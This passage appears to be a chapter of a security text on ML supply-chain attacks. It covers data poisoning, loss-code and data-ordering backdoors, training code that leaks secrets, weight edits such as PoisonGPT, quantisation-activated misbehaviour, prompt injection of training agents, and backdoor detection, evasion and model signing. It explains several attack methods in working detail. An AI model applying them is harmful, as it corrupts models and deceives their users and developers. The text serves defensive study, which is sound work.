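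Suppose a model has a single weight, w, and a loss of w². The gradient is 2w, and the loss is lowest when w is 0. With a learning rate of 0.1, each training step multiplies the weight by 0.8, so a starting weight of 1 shrinks to about 0.11 after ten steps. With a learning rate of 1.1, each step multiplies the weight by −1.2, so it grows to about 6.2 after ten steps. An attacker could therefore ruin this run by changing one number in a settings file. Leaving the rate at 0.1 but changing the minus sign in the optimiser to a plus would have the same result.

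### A dataset that ran code

Some datasets come with a script or template for preparing their examples. In July 2026, an intruder used both in a malicious dataset to run code on one of Hugging Face's data-processing machines, according to the company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). From that machine, the intruder gained wider access and collected passwords and keys for other systems. Hugging Face closed both routes and found no evidence of tampering with public models or datasets.

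The dataset caused the software that processed it to run code contained in the dataset, even though nobody was training a model on it. A trainer who prepares data with a similar loader runs the same risk before the first training step. Trainers can avoid these two routes by accepting only plain formats, such as tables of text, and reading them with trusted code.

### The ByteDance case

ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern, Tian Keyu, in August 2024 and later sued him. According to TechNode (2024), the company alleged that Tian had tampered with code in a research team's training project in June and July because he was unhappy with how the team allocated resources. ByteDance sought 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) in damages, plus expenses and a public apology. It said the interference had not affected its official projects.

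Rumours on Chinese social media had described a much larger attack, and *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern* (Rogelberg, 2024) put the damage at $10 million. According to *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (Yang, 2026), ByteDance called reports of 8,000 affected graphics processors and losses of more than $10 million seriously exaggerated.

The court ordered Tian to pay 500,000 yuan and forfeit all his internship wages. Yang reports that the court treated his conduct as a breach of contract. ByteDance appealed, and the appeal was still under way in October 2026, according to iFeng's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026).

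On a podcast that month, Tian admitted using a program written by GPT to stop another intern's training jobs about five times in roughly ten days. He said he was angry that this intern had been stopping other people's jobs, and he denied poisoning anything.

Former colleagues then published a report with far more serious allegations. According to iFeng's *被字节开除的田柯宇称“模型投毒”为朴素的正义 投毒事件受害者发声反驳* (2026), they say the trouble began in March 2024. In their account, someone altered a shared copy of the weights of T5, a language model that one project used to process text, and training recovered only after the project's author downloaded the weights again. The report also describes scripts that replaced PyTorch files and restored the original dates and permissions. Huxiu's *双面田柯宇* (2026) adds that the scripts allegedly found in Tian's folder included a reversed optimiser and code that occasionally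 made the machines lock up while communicating.

These allegations come from one side, and Tian had not responded to them publicly by mid-October. Coverage of the court's decision does not suggest that the court endorsed them. If they are true, comparing hashes would have exposed both the altered weights and the replaced PyTorch files, whatever dates the files carried. Someone would have had to run the comparison from a separate machine, because an attacker with administrator access could also tamper with the hashing program.

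Sing Tao Headline's *AI算法工程师做内鬼 17小时清空公司AI游戏89TB数据* (2026) reports another Chinese case, in which an engineer surnamed Wang used an old account to delete 89 terabytes of another department's training material and model files in Beijing. The deletion ran for 17 hours before staff stopped it. Wang was sentenced to five years and ten months in prison for damaging a computer system, and lost an appeal. A backup can reverse an obvious deletion like this, but a subtle change to training code may be copied into the backup too.

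### Changing only the order of the data

An attacker can also harm training by changing the order of the examples, without altering the model's code or any example in the dataset. Suppose each example moves a single weight halfway towards its own target, and the weight starts at 0. If the targets are 4 and then 0, the weight goes to 2 and ends at 1. If the same two examples are used in the opposite order, the weight stays at 0 and then ends at 2.

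In *Manipulating SGD with Data Ordering Attacks* (2021), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues turned this effect into an attack. During the first pass through the data, malicious code collects the examples and trains a small model on them. It then ranks the examples by that model's loss and supplies them in a harmful order, such as lowest loss first. The researchers suggest that the code could be in the training software, the operating system or the disk that holds the data. A disk's controller probably lacks the computing power to train even a small model, but it could carry out the attack if given a prepared order, and every file would still match its hash.

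The table shows results for CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes.

| What the attacker does | Is each picture still used once per pass? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | 90.5% accuracy |
| Reorders whole batches | Yes | 78–80% accuracy |
| Regroups the pictures into different batches | Yes | 26–31% accuracy at best |
| Replaces batches with chosen pictures | No | A backdoor that works on up to 91% of pictures with the trigger |

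The models trained on regrouped pictures were most accurate in the first pass, while the attacker was still collecting examples. After that, they did little better than guessing. In one test, the researchers reordered the batches only in the tenth pass, and accuracy was still about 3% lower at the hundredth. Reordering whole batches barely affected a model that classified news stories, however.

The paper attributes the backdoor to changing the data order, but the attack also has to repeat some pictures and leave others out, so that their combined effect on the weights imitates that of pictures with the trigger. An auditor could detect this by counting how often each picture appears. The 91% figure is for an attacker who can see the model during training and a trigger that covers 30% of the picture. With a less effective trigger, the attack succeeded between 16% and 34% of the time, compared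 with about 10% for a model without a backdoor.

Changing the seed that sets the data order is a weaker attack, because it normally replaces one random order with another. An attacker could try many seeds and keep the one that harms the model most, but random orders are unlikely to come close to one sorted by loss.

Li, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Neurons Die*, tried a more limited reordering. They chose 100 of 60,000 pictures of handwritten digits and put them at the start of training. After five passes, accuracy was 95.0%, compared with 95.9% for the normal order. This is weak evidence of an effect, because the researchers ran each version only once, and moving 50 pictures did less harm than moving 20. Adding 200 synthetic pictures, all labelled as the same digit, lowered accuracy much further, to 86–88% in most cases, even though the victim shuffled the data.

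### Altered loss code

Changing the code that computes the loss is a more dependable way to plant a backdoor. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov (2020), in *Blind Backdoors in Deep Learning Models*, call their attack blind because the attacker supplies only code and never sees the training data, the run or the finished model. For each batch, the code computes the ordinary loss, L_main. It also makes copies of the examples, adds a trigger to each and gives them the labels the attacker wants. The loss on these copies is L_backdoor. The code then reports a combined loss to the rest of the training script:

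L = a × L_main + b × L_backdoor, where a + b = 1

Suppose the model judges whether film reviews are positive or negative, and the attacker wants it to label any review that mentions Ed Wood as positive. The batch contains one negative review. The malicious code adds a copy that mentions Ed Wood and labels it positive. Each loss is −ln(p), where p is the probability the model gives to the supplied label. With a and b both equal to 0.5, three possible models have these losses:

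| Model | Chance of "positive", original review | Chance of "positive", copy with the name | L_main | L_backdoor | L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, ignores the name | 10% | 10% | 0.105 | 2.303 | 1.204 |
| Undecided about both | 50% | 50% | 0.693 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| Has the backdoor | 10% | 95% | 0.105 | 0.051 | 0.078 |

A model that gives both reviews the same probability cannot reduce the combined loss below 0.693. To go lower, it has to treat the name differently, so an ordinary optimiser pushes the weights towards the backdoor as it reduces the loss.

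An attacker cannot know in advance which values of a and b will suit the victim's model, so the code computes them during training, using the values that make the combined gradient as short as possible. Suppose a model has two weights, the gradient of L_main is (1, 0) and the gradient of L_backdoor is (0, 2). Setting a to 0.8 and b to 0.2 gives a combined gradient of (0.8, 0.4). A small step in the opposite direction lowers both losses at the same rate, so neither task dominates training.

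In the experiments, the attack had almost no effect on ordinary accuracy.

| Main task | Trigger and intended result | Main accuracy without and with the attack | Backdoor accuracy without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naming objects in photos | A nine-pixel pattern makes the answer "hen" | 65.3%, 65.3% | 0%, 99% |
| Naming objects, starting from a trained model | One pixel makes the answer "hen" | 69.1%, 68.9% | 0%, 99% |
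| Judging film reviews | The name Ed Wood makes the answer "positive" | 91.4%, 91.3% | 53%, 98% |
| Counting faces | One pixel makes the model identify any of four people | 87.3%, 86.9% | 4%, 62% |

The film review backdoor is especially practical because any reviewer who mentions the name triggers it unintentionally. The face-counting backdoor gives the model a new and more invasive function, identifying people. Its 62% accuracy is far below that of the other backdoors, but this task is much harder than always giving the same answer.

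Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov found that the tests supplied with three popular machine learning libraries checked the shape of the loss, meaning how its numbers were arranged, but not its value. Comparing the value with a separately calculated one would catch the simplest version of the attack. Some versions add the backdoor only after the loss falls below a threshold, so a test on an untrained model could miss them. The attack's extra calculations slow training, which helps a victim detect it only if they know how long the run should take. The researchers acknowledge that reading the code carefully can reveal the attack.

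### Training code that memorises private data

Malicious training code can also store a client's data in the model. *Machine Learning Models that Remember Too Much* (Song, Ristenpart and Shmatikov, 2017) considers a client who runs a supplier's code on private data in a secure environment, where the code cannot contact the supplier. The client later publishes the model or lets others query it, and the supplier extracts the data from the model.

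If the supplier can obtain the weights, the code can overwrite their least significant bits with private data. A face classifier in the study had 880,000 weights. The lowest 16 bits of each 32-bit weight would together hold about 14 million bits, enough for 625 uncompressed greyscale pictures of 67 by 42 pixels. The other 16 bits usually give enough precision for the model to work normally. One text classifier leaked 70% of its 10,000 training documents without losing accuracy.

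Two other methods add a term to the loss that makes the weights' values, or their signs, match the private data. Quantising the model would probably destroy anything hidden in the lowest bits, but many of the signs would survive.

When outsiders can only query the model, the code adds artificial inputs to the training set and uses their labels to encode the data. The supplier later submits the same inputs and reads the model's answers. A model with two possible answers reveals one bit per query. The researchers recovered 17 complete faces from such a model. A greyscale picture of 50 by 50 pixels, at 8 bits per pixel, would take 20,000 queries, so a limit on queries would slow the attack considerably.

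Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Secret Stealing Attacks on Local LLM Fine-Tuning through Supply-Chain Model Code Backdoors*, extended the idea to language models. Their malicious code is in a Python file that defines the network, and the victim has to run this file to load the model. When the victim fine-tunes the model (trains it further on their own data), the code searches that data for text that resembles passwords and API keys, then trains the model to reveal each one in response to a numbered query. A check code stored with each secret helps the attacker tell real secrets from invented ones.

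This hidden training has its own loss, L_hidden, which would normally raise the loss shown to the victim. The code avoids this by reporting:

L_reported = L_main + L_hidden − C

C has the same value as L_hidden, but the software treats it as a constant when it computes the gradient. If L_main is 0.8 and L_hidden is 2.5, the reported loss, L_main + L_hidden − C, is 0.8 + 2.5 − 2.5 = 0.8, so a graph of the loss looks much like that of a normal run. But a constant has a gradient of zero, so subtracting C doesn't cancel the gradient of L_hidden, which still changes the weights.

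In the main tests, the attack recovered between 98% and 100% of the synthetic secrets that the researchers had planted, while an earlier method that relied on poisoned weights recovered none. The secrets made up about 0.37% of the text. When their share rose to 0.68%, recovery from the smallest model fell to 67%. Four code-scanning tools raised no alerts, and Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to identify the attack in 30 audits. The attack also made training 13.8% slower.

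Keeping the training machine offline does not stop this attack, because the secrets leave inside the model. Adding random noise during training stopped it, but also removed more than half of the improvement from fine-tuning, and malicious code could turn the noise off. The most direct defence is to refuse custom model code, but that rules out many models. Nearly half of the 60 most popular text-generation models on Hugging Face required such code.

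### Poisoned training data

An attacker who cannot change the code may still be able to publish text that trainers will collect. Earlier studies assumed that the attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, which would be an enormous amount of text for a large model. A study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute found that the number of poisoned documents matters much more than their share.

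In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion weights. Each poisoned document contained some ordinary text, a trigger phrase and then gibberish. The attack failed with 100 of these documents in the training data, but with 250, models of every size produced gibberish after the trigger and wrote normally otherwise.

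The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, the pieces into which a model divides text, so 250 of them contained 420,000 tokens. They made up 0.00016% of the 260 billion tokens used to train the largest model. Fine-tuning gave a similar result. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger, and increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed.

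Getting 250 documents into a training set may be feasible. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's text, or about 0.27% of one widely used training collection.

However, producing gibberish is a simple behaviour, and more complex ones may require more poison. The researchers also say explicitly that they did not test whether the backdoor survives post-training, the later stages that turn a raw language model into an assistant. Continued training on clean text gradually weakened a related backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) nonetheless cites the study as evidence that such backdoors survive post-training. On this question, Souly and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Zhang and others, which found that a gibberish backdoor survived in models with up to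 7 billion weights when 0.1% of the training data was poisoned.

Later work also suggests that 250 is not a universal threshold. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) used fine-tuning examples to pass misaligned behaviour from one model to another. In training sets of about 30,000 examples, 250 poisoned examples did not pass it on, and between 750 and 3,000 did so only weakly and in some runs. This is a different task from producing gibberish after a trigger, so the two results do not conflict. Clean data also did more than dilute the poison. A particular name in the prompt increased misbehaviour under both scoring methods only in models trained on a mixture of poisoned and clean examples.

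*A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) gives a mathematical account in which the effect of poison scales differently across training regimes. The number of poisoned examples an attack needs may therefore stay nearly constant only under some conditions.

Post-training gives attackers more openings because it uses several datasets, which may come from different suppliers. *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026) reports that poisoning 2% of the examples that teach a model to refuse harmful requests made the attack succeed more than 90% of the time with the trigger present and almost never without it. A developer who tested only harmful requests without the trigger would conclude that the safety training had worked.

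### Instructions that AI agents carry out

An AI agent that sets up a training run may read a README, comments in code, error logs and web pages. An attacker who can write to any of these can try prompt injection, planting text that the agent will treat as an instruction. In a training repository, the planted text might be an instruction to install a malicious package or download a different dataset.

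The attacker may not know what else the agent will read, or in what order. *ObliInjection* (2025) presents an attack for this situation, in which the attacker controls one of several pieces of text. The method searches for wording that works well on average when the pieces appear in random order. The attack applies to agents that combine several sources, not to training in particular, but an agent working through a repository is in much the same position.

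Injected text can also affect future agents, because developers often train agents on traces, the records of actions an agent took while completing a task. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) shows that a small amount of poisoned trace data can plant a backdoor. The compromised agents completed ordinary tasks as successfully as clean ones, and ready-made filters did not reliably identify the poisoned traces. The paper also considers an attacker who controls only the environment where a developer collects traces, such as a website the agent visits. The developer may then record the agent's response to the attacker's text and use it as a training example.

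Neither paper shows how often an agent would follow a harmful step in a training guide. Some harmful steps would be hard to recognise, because a genuine guide might also include a new learning rate or an instruction to skip a data filter. Running the agent in a sandbox can protect the machine from a malicious package, but it does not protect the model from a bad setting. To catch a bad setting, someone has to compare the agent's code, data sources and settings with an approved version before training starts.

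## Tampering with the weights themselves

A model package can be malicious even if nothing in it runs code, because altered weights change the model's answers. An attacker can download a published model, change its weights on their own computer and pass on the result as a valid safetensors file, without having to slip poisoned data or altered code into someone else's training run.

### Editing a stored fact

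Huynh and Hardouin describe in *PoisonGPT* (2023) how they edited GPT-J-6B, an open model from the research group EleutherAI, to credit the Soviet cosmonaut Yuri Gagarin with the first moon landing and otherwise perform as before. Their company, Mithril Security, uploaded the altered model to Hugging Face under the name "EleuterAI", with one letter missing. According to the AI Incident Database, the page warned that this was not the real EleutherAI and that the model was for research only, but did not reveal the false answer. Barracuda's *PoisonGPT* (2025) reports a 0.1% difference in accuracy between the original and altered models on standard tests. Such tests contain few, if any, questions about the fact an attacker has chosen.

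Red Hat Research's *LLM Forensics* connects this kind of attack with Rank-One Model Editing, a technique that researchers published in 2022 for beneficial uses. It treats one layer of the network as a lookup table. The layer multiplies an input k, which represents the subject of a question, by a table of weights W, and the result leads to the answer. To make k produce a new result v*, a simplified version of the method replaces W with:

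W′ = W + (v* − Wk)kᵀ / (kᵀk)

Suppose W has rows (1, 0) and (0, 1), so it returns every input unchanged. The input k = (1, 0) stands for the moon landing, and the result (1, 0) leads to "Armstrong". The attacker wants the result to be (0, 1), which leads to "Gagarin". The formula gives a new table with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1), which turns (1, 0) into (0, 1) and still returns the unrelated input (0, 1) unchanged. The edit also changes the results for inputs that partly resemble k, so the full method adjusts it to limit this effect.

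### Fine-tuning in a backdoor

A backdoor stays hidden until its trigger appears, unlike an edited fact, which misleads everyone who asks about it. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, built a simple example by fine-tuning small language models on questions about capital cities. When a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model correctly answers Lima. If the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", the model agrees that it is Quito. The trigger appeared in 12.5% of the training examples. Typical backdoored models followed the wrong suggestion almost every time the trigger was present, and their accuracy without it stayed at about 88%.

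Odd trigger phrases can stand out in a text. *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026) describes a shift towards triggers that blend into ordinary requests, and some attacks spread the trigger over several parts of the prompt. The paper also cites evidence that backdoors can survive safety training, so fine-tuning a downloaded model may not remove them.

### Changing a few stored bits

A change to a single bit can alter what a network computes. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format for weights, one bit holds the sign, eight hold the exponent (the power of two that sets the number's size) and seven hold the remaining digits. The single neuron in the earlier example computed "and" when b was −1.5. Flipping the last exponent bit changes b to −0.75, and the neuron then computes "or".

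Most random flips are less useful to an attacker. Flipping the lowest bit of a weight of 0.5 gives about 0.504, which rarely matters, while flipping the highest exponent bit gives about 1.7 × 10³⁸, which would probably wreck the model's output. To get a particular behaviour, an attacker has to work out which bits to change, which normally requires a copy of the weights.

Planting a complete backdoor requires changing more than one bit but can leave nearly all of the file unchanged. Khilar cites an attack called TrojFM, which changed only the entries in Llama-3-8B that turn the trigger's tokens into numbers. It succeeded between 93.5% and 98.3% of the time.

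### Weights that misbehave only after quantisation

Quantisation moves each weight to a nearby point on a coarse grid. Suppose the grid points are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on. A weight of 0.149 becomes 0.1 and a weight of 0.151 becomes 0.2, so a difference of 0.002 grows to 0.1. Suppose also that a model adds up 100 equal weights and writes insecure code whenever the total is above 17. If each weight is 0.151, quantisation raises the total from 15.1 to 20, and the model starts writing insecure code.

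| Model | Each weight | Total | Each weight after rounding | Total after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.149 | 14.9 | 0.1 | 10 |
| Attacker's | 0.151 | 15.1 | 0.2 | 20 |

Both models write secure code at full precision. After rounding, only the attacker's model writes insecure code.

An attacker can build such a model in four steps:

1. Fine-tune a model until it misbehaves, then quantise it.
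2. For each weight, find the range of values that round to the same grid point. For 0.2, this is 0.15 to 0.25.
3. Fine-tune the full-precision model to behave well, keeping every weight inside its range.
4. Publish the result. Anyone who quantises it restores the misbehaviour.

The most common GGUF methods, called k-quants, make the second step harder because they have no fixed grid. They divide each block of 256 weights into groups of 16 or 32 and search for the grid spacing that best fits each group. Changing one weight can shift the grid for its neighbours, so the attacker cannot calculate exact ranges.

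Egashira, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found that approximate ranges are good enough for the attack. They let each weight move only between its malicious value and its value after quantisation. For example, a weight of 0.22 that k-quants store as 0.20 can move only between those two values. They also froze the weights with the most influence on the quantisation grid, which left about 75–82% of the weights free to change. To attack nine GGUF formats at once, they widened the narrower ranges, because the ranges for different formats did not always overlap.

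The researchers assumed that an honest third party converts the model, as bartowski does for many of the models on Hugging Face. These are their results for Llama 3.1 8B with a popular 4-bit format:

| Measure | Original, full precision | Attacked, full precision | Attacked, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code completions with no detected vulnerability | 71.5% | 99.9% | 20.0% |
| Harmless requests refused | 0.7% | 1.4% | 24.2% |
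| Answers that mention McDonald's | 0.1% | 0.6% | 86.9% |

Each row comes from a separate attack. In the code attack, the full-precision model looked safer than the original, so a careful buyer might have preferred it. The score on a general-knowledge test fell only from 65.7% to 64.6% after conversion, which gave little warning. When one model was built to target all nine formats, 11.3% to 44.4% of its completions were free of detected vulnerabilities, depending on the format.

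In a further test on four smaller models, the attack caused quantisation to remove safety training. Attempts to bypass the safety rules succeeded 75.0–93.7% of the time on the quantised versions, compared with 0–14.7% on the same models at full precision.

The attack carried over only partly to other quantisation methods. On a small Qwen model, HQQ triggered insecure code about as effectively as GGUF, but McDonald's appeared in 1.3% of answers with HQQ, compared with 40.2% with GGUF.

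Converters can defend against the attack by adding a little random noise to the weights before rounding. In the example with 100 weights, noise would make nearly half of the 0.151 weights round down to 0.1, so the total would be about 15. Egashira and colleagues found that noise restored the original level of code security, but the right amount of noise differed tenfold between two models, and too much made the model worse. Users can also test the quantised file they plan to run, rather than rely on tests of the original. Testing would quickly expose a model that keeps mentioning McDonald's, though insecure code is easier to miss.

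### Malware in the low-order bits

An attacker can also use weights to hide data. Overwriting the lowest 8 bits of a 32-bit weight changes its value by at most about 0.003%. Each weight then holds one hidden byte, so a million weights can hold a one-megabyte program while the model's answers stay almost the same.

The program hidden in the weights stays inactive until another program extracts and starts it. A phrase typed into the chat can't cause this unless the model controls a tool that can do both. A backdoor needs no extraction because the altered weights produce the harmful output directly.

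A hidden program and a learned backdoor need different remedies. Replacing the lowest bits of the weights with random bits destroys a hidden program, even an undetected one, but would do little to a learned backdoor.

### What a hash would catch

Tampering with weights can mean editing a fact, fine-tuning in a backdoor, changing a bit or hiding malware. A hash exposes any of these if an interceptor made the change, but not if a malicious publisher did. If an impersonator made it, the result depends on where the user gets the hash. PoisonGPT would have failed a check against EleutherAI's own hash but passed one against a hash from the imitation page.

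Backdoors activated by quantisation are harder to detect because two files are involved. If an interceptor alters the full-precision model before conversion, whoever converts it can detect the change by checking the file against the trainer's hash. Someone who downloads only the converted file cannot, because its hash matches the file the converter made. Checking the hash also does not detect bits that an attacker flips in memory after the model is loaded, because the file on disk stays the same.

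Against a malicious publisher, then, users need a way to find or remove a backdoor in the weights themselves.

### Backdoors that no efficient test can detect

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim, Vaikuntanathan and Zamir, 2022) proved that some backdoors escape every practical test. The paper considers a client, such as a bank that decides on loans, that pays an outside company to train a classifier with two possible answers. Instead of running the agreed training method, a dishonest company can produce a backdoored classifier and a secret key. Anyone with the key can then reverse the decision on any loan application by changing it slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the amount.

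A backdoor is "undetectable" if no algorithm that runs in polynomial time (a standard definition of efficient computation) can tell the backdoored classifier from an honestly trained one noticeably better than by guessing. Black-box undetectability means this holds for a tester who can only submit inputs and see answers. White-box undetectability is much stronger, because it holds even for a tester who has all the weights and the training data.

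| Construction | Models covered | Kind of undetectability | Assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital signatures | Any classifier | Black-box | Some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse |
| Random Fourier features | Networks with one hidden layer of cosine units and random first-layer weights | White-box | Certain problems about lattices, regular grids of points in many dimensions, are hard |
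| Random ReLU features | Networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which replace negative numbers with zero | White-box | Finding a faint pattern planted in random data is hard |

The signature construction adds a small circuit that checks whether one part of the classifier's input is a valid signature for another part. If it is, the circuit sets the classifier's output. A tester without the key cannot produce a valid signature, so testing never activates the circuit. However, someone who reads the weights may well notice it.

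In the cosine construction, the company follows the agreed training method exactly and cheats only on the random numbers for the first layer. The network computes:

answer = sign of Σ wᵢ cos(2π(gᵢ·x + bᵢ))

Here x is the input, and gᵢ and bᵢ are the random numbers. The company draws them from a distribution that looks random but has a secret direction. Adding the key to x changes every gᵢ·x by about one half, plus or minus a whole number. This reverses the sign of every term, and so of the answer. For example, cos(2π × 0.1) is about 0.81, while cos(2π × 0.6) is about −0.81. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can recover the key by subtracting one from the other. In the signature construction, seeing such examples doesn't help.

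The researchers also proved that a company can rewrite any network so that gradient descent, the standard way to fine-tune, leaves its weights unchanged. A client could not train away a backdoor in such a network, but would notice that fine-tuning had no effect.

The paper's theorem proves that some backdoors in classifiers are undetectable, so its conclusion that detection is impossible holds only for a general test meant to catch every backdoor. An attacker who plants a backdoor in some other way has no guarantee that it will be undetectable, and may leave obvious traces. The white-box proofs also cover only small networks with a random first layer, whereas the developers of a language model train all its layers. Khilar cites later proofs for some image networks and for a class of deeper networks, where even a tester with unlimited computing power would fail. These proofs still assume that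 the attacker constructs the weights.

### Why poisoned data cannot hide a trigger as well

How an attacker installs a backdoor affects how well they can hide it. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) considers attackers who influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those labels teaches the model a secret trigger rule, a defender with as many labelled examples as the attacker used can recover the rule by repeating the training. If the rule is too hard to learn this way, the model cannot learn it either, and the attack fails.

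Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7–9 billion weights, using lists of 16 numbers between 0 and 1,023. Under the easy rule, a list was a trigger if the number in one secret position was at least 512. Under the hard rule, the attacker multiplied each number by a secret value, added the results, divided by 1,024 and checked whether the remainder was at least 512. With 10,000 triggers in the training data, the two sides classified new lists with these accuracies:

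| Rule | Backdoored model | Defender's reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Easy | 86–94% | 85–93% |
| Hard | 50–51% | 48–51% |

Guessing between the two possible answers would score 50%. The models had memorised many of their training examples under the hard rule, but could not apply the rule to new examples.

In practice, defenders rarely have thousands of labelled triggers. Kaneko also tested a defender who used examples proposed by an existing trigger-finding method, on backdoors that needed several phrases together. This defender did as well as with perfect labels when the trigger had one or two phrases, but usually failed when it had ten. The proof also doesn't cover a publisher who writes the weights directly, which anyone who distributes a weights file can do, so it limits people who poison public training data much more than it limits a malicious publisher.

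### Removing backdoors without finding them

Users may be able to remove a backdoor that they cannot detect. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) adapts a technique from the 1980s for correcting faulty programs. Suppose a program adds and subtracts numbers modulo 100 but gets a random 15% of calculations wrong. To compute 30 + 45, the user picks a random number, say 12, and asks for 30 + 12 and 45 − 12. The user then asks the program to add the answers, 42 and 33, which gives 75. All three calculations are correct about 61% of the time (0.85³). If the user repeats this with other random numbers and takes the most common answer, the result is almost always right, even if the program gets 30 + 45 itself wrong.

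The method can be applied to a model by replacing a suspicious input with random ones that the attacker could not have prepared for. It needs no access to the weights, but the correct answers must follow a suitable mathematical pattern. The proofs cover tasks whose answers are close to a linear function, a polynomial or certain simple yes-or-no functions, such as shallow decision trees. Nobody has shown that open-ended conversation has such a pattern, and the researchers describe their results as preliminary.

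The 2022 paper offered a simpler defence, which runs the model on several noisy copies of the input and averages the answers. It works only if the noise is larger than the change that activates the backdoor, so an attacker who knows the amount of noise can design the backdoor around a larger change.

For language models, removal relies on further training and has no comparable proof. *BackFlush* (2026) reports that its best version cut the success rate of several kinds of trigger from 95–99% to below 1% without making the model noticeably worse at predicting text. Another version cut it to 1–4% but damaged the model. The final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence agencies, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes removing every trace of a backdoor without harming the model as an unsolved problem.

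### How well detectors work on language models

Reese and colleagues compare two ways to find a backdoor in a finished model. Weight analysis looks for unusual patterns in the model's weights. It is fast but much less reliable on large models. Khilar cites one such detector whose score fell from a perfect 1.00 on models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 on models with 7 billion, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. Trigger inversion searches for an input that activates the backdoor. It takes more computing but was arguably the most successful approach in the programme. Language models, however, allow far too many inputs to search them all.

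In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) narrow the search for a trigger by getting the model to reproduce its own poisoned training data. Their scanner, developed at Microsoft, gives the model only the markers that normally come before a user's message and collects 510 outputs under different settings. It picks out recurring strings and tests whether each one changes the model's behaviour in ways typical of a trigger, such as making its answers less varied. The scanner often needs only part of the trigger. In one small model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time.

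Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, train a clean public model to imitate the suspect model's internal calculations on ordinary prompts, then look for prompts on which the two models still differ. Khilar's method subtracts the original base model's weights from the suspect model's and measures how strongly the remaining changes affect each token in the vocabulary, without running the suspect model. Because any fine-tuning affects some tokens more than others, it compares the results with those for about five clean fine-tuned models. A fourth method, from *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026), feeds the model's answers back to it as new prompts and needs no access to the weights.

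| Method | Test | Result | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's scanner | 41 backdoored language models | Detected 36, with no false alarms | Missed 5 |
| Activation matching | 8 backdoored models, 518 groups of prompts | Ranking score of 0.30–0.74, against about 0.02 for a random order | Gives a ranking for a person to read, not a verdict |
| Khilar's weight comparison | 14 backdoored models with under 400 million weights | Top candidate was part of the trigger in all 14 | Found 0 of 2 triggers when the attacker trained against the method |
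| Output-to-input loops | 6 fine-tuned models | Found a trigger in 2.16% of attempts | Found nothing in one model; false alarms in 0.17% of attempts on clean models |

The figures for Microsoft's scanner come from Khilar's summary. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that the scanner was tested on models with 270 million to 14 billion weights and works best when the trigger produces one fixed response. A backdoor that makes the model write varied insecure code is harder to find. The scanner also depends on the model having memorised the poisoned data, and Haselhorst and colleagues found only weak evidence of such memorisation in a model they had backdoored themselves.

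The results may somewhat overstate how well activation matching works. The researchers deliberately included a few groups of prompts on subjects close to the triggers, reasoning that any large collection would contain some. The ranking would be less helpful to a defender whose collection had no such prompts.

Triggers based on meaning, such as a statement that the year is 2028, are especially difficult to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues recovered them in simple demonstration models but failed in more realistic settings, even though they already knew what the backdoor did.

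A detector can also check each input while the model is in use. For a simple trigger in Llama 3.1 8B, *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) reports a probability of 0.987–0.992 that the detector rates a random triggered input as more suspicious than a random ordinary one. If triggers are rare, most of its alarms could still be false, as with a scanner that checks a whole model hub.

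Attackers who know how a detector works can try to train a model to evade it. Khilar added the detection formula to the training objective as a penalty, and the detector no longer ranked the trigger first in either of the two designs tested. The backdoor still worked every time, and accuracy on ordinary questions stayed the same. Activation matching held up better in its own test, where Haselhorst and colleagues could hide the backdoor only by weakening it. But they tested only one natural form of attack, so a malicious publisher might find another that works.

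## Signing a model and checking the signature

If a publisher signs a package, a user can reliably check whether it is the one the publisher released, even though no known test reliably finds every backdoor in a model's weights. OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) is a signing scheme from the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first stable version of the OMS software in April 2025.

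### From files to a signature

Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a signature that covers all the files in a package together. The publisher's software creates it in five steps:

1. It hashes each file, typically with a function called SHA-256.
2. It lists each file's path and hash in a manifest, in a fixed order, so that the same files always produce the same manifest.
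3. It puts the manifest into an in-toto statement, a standard layout for claims about files.
4. It signs the statement and stores the statement and signature together in a format called DSSE (Dead Simple Signing Envelope).
5. It adds what users need to check the signature, such as a certificate, and saves everything as one small file beside the model.

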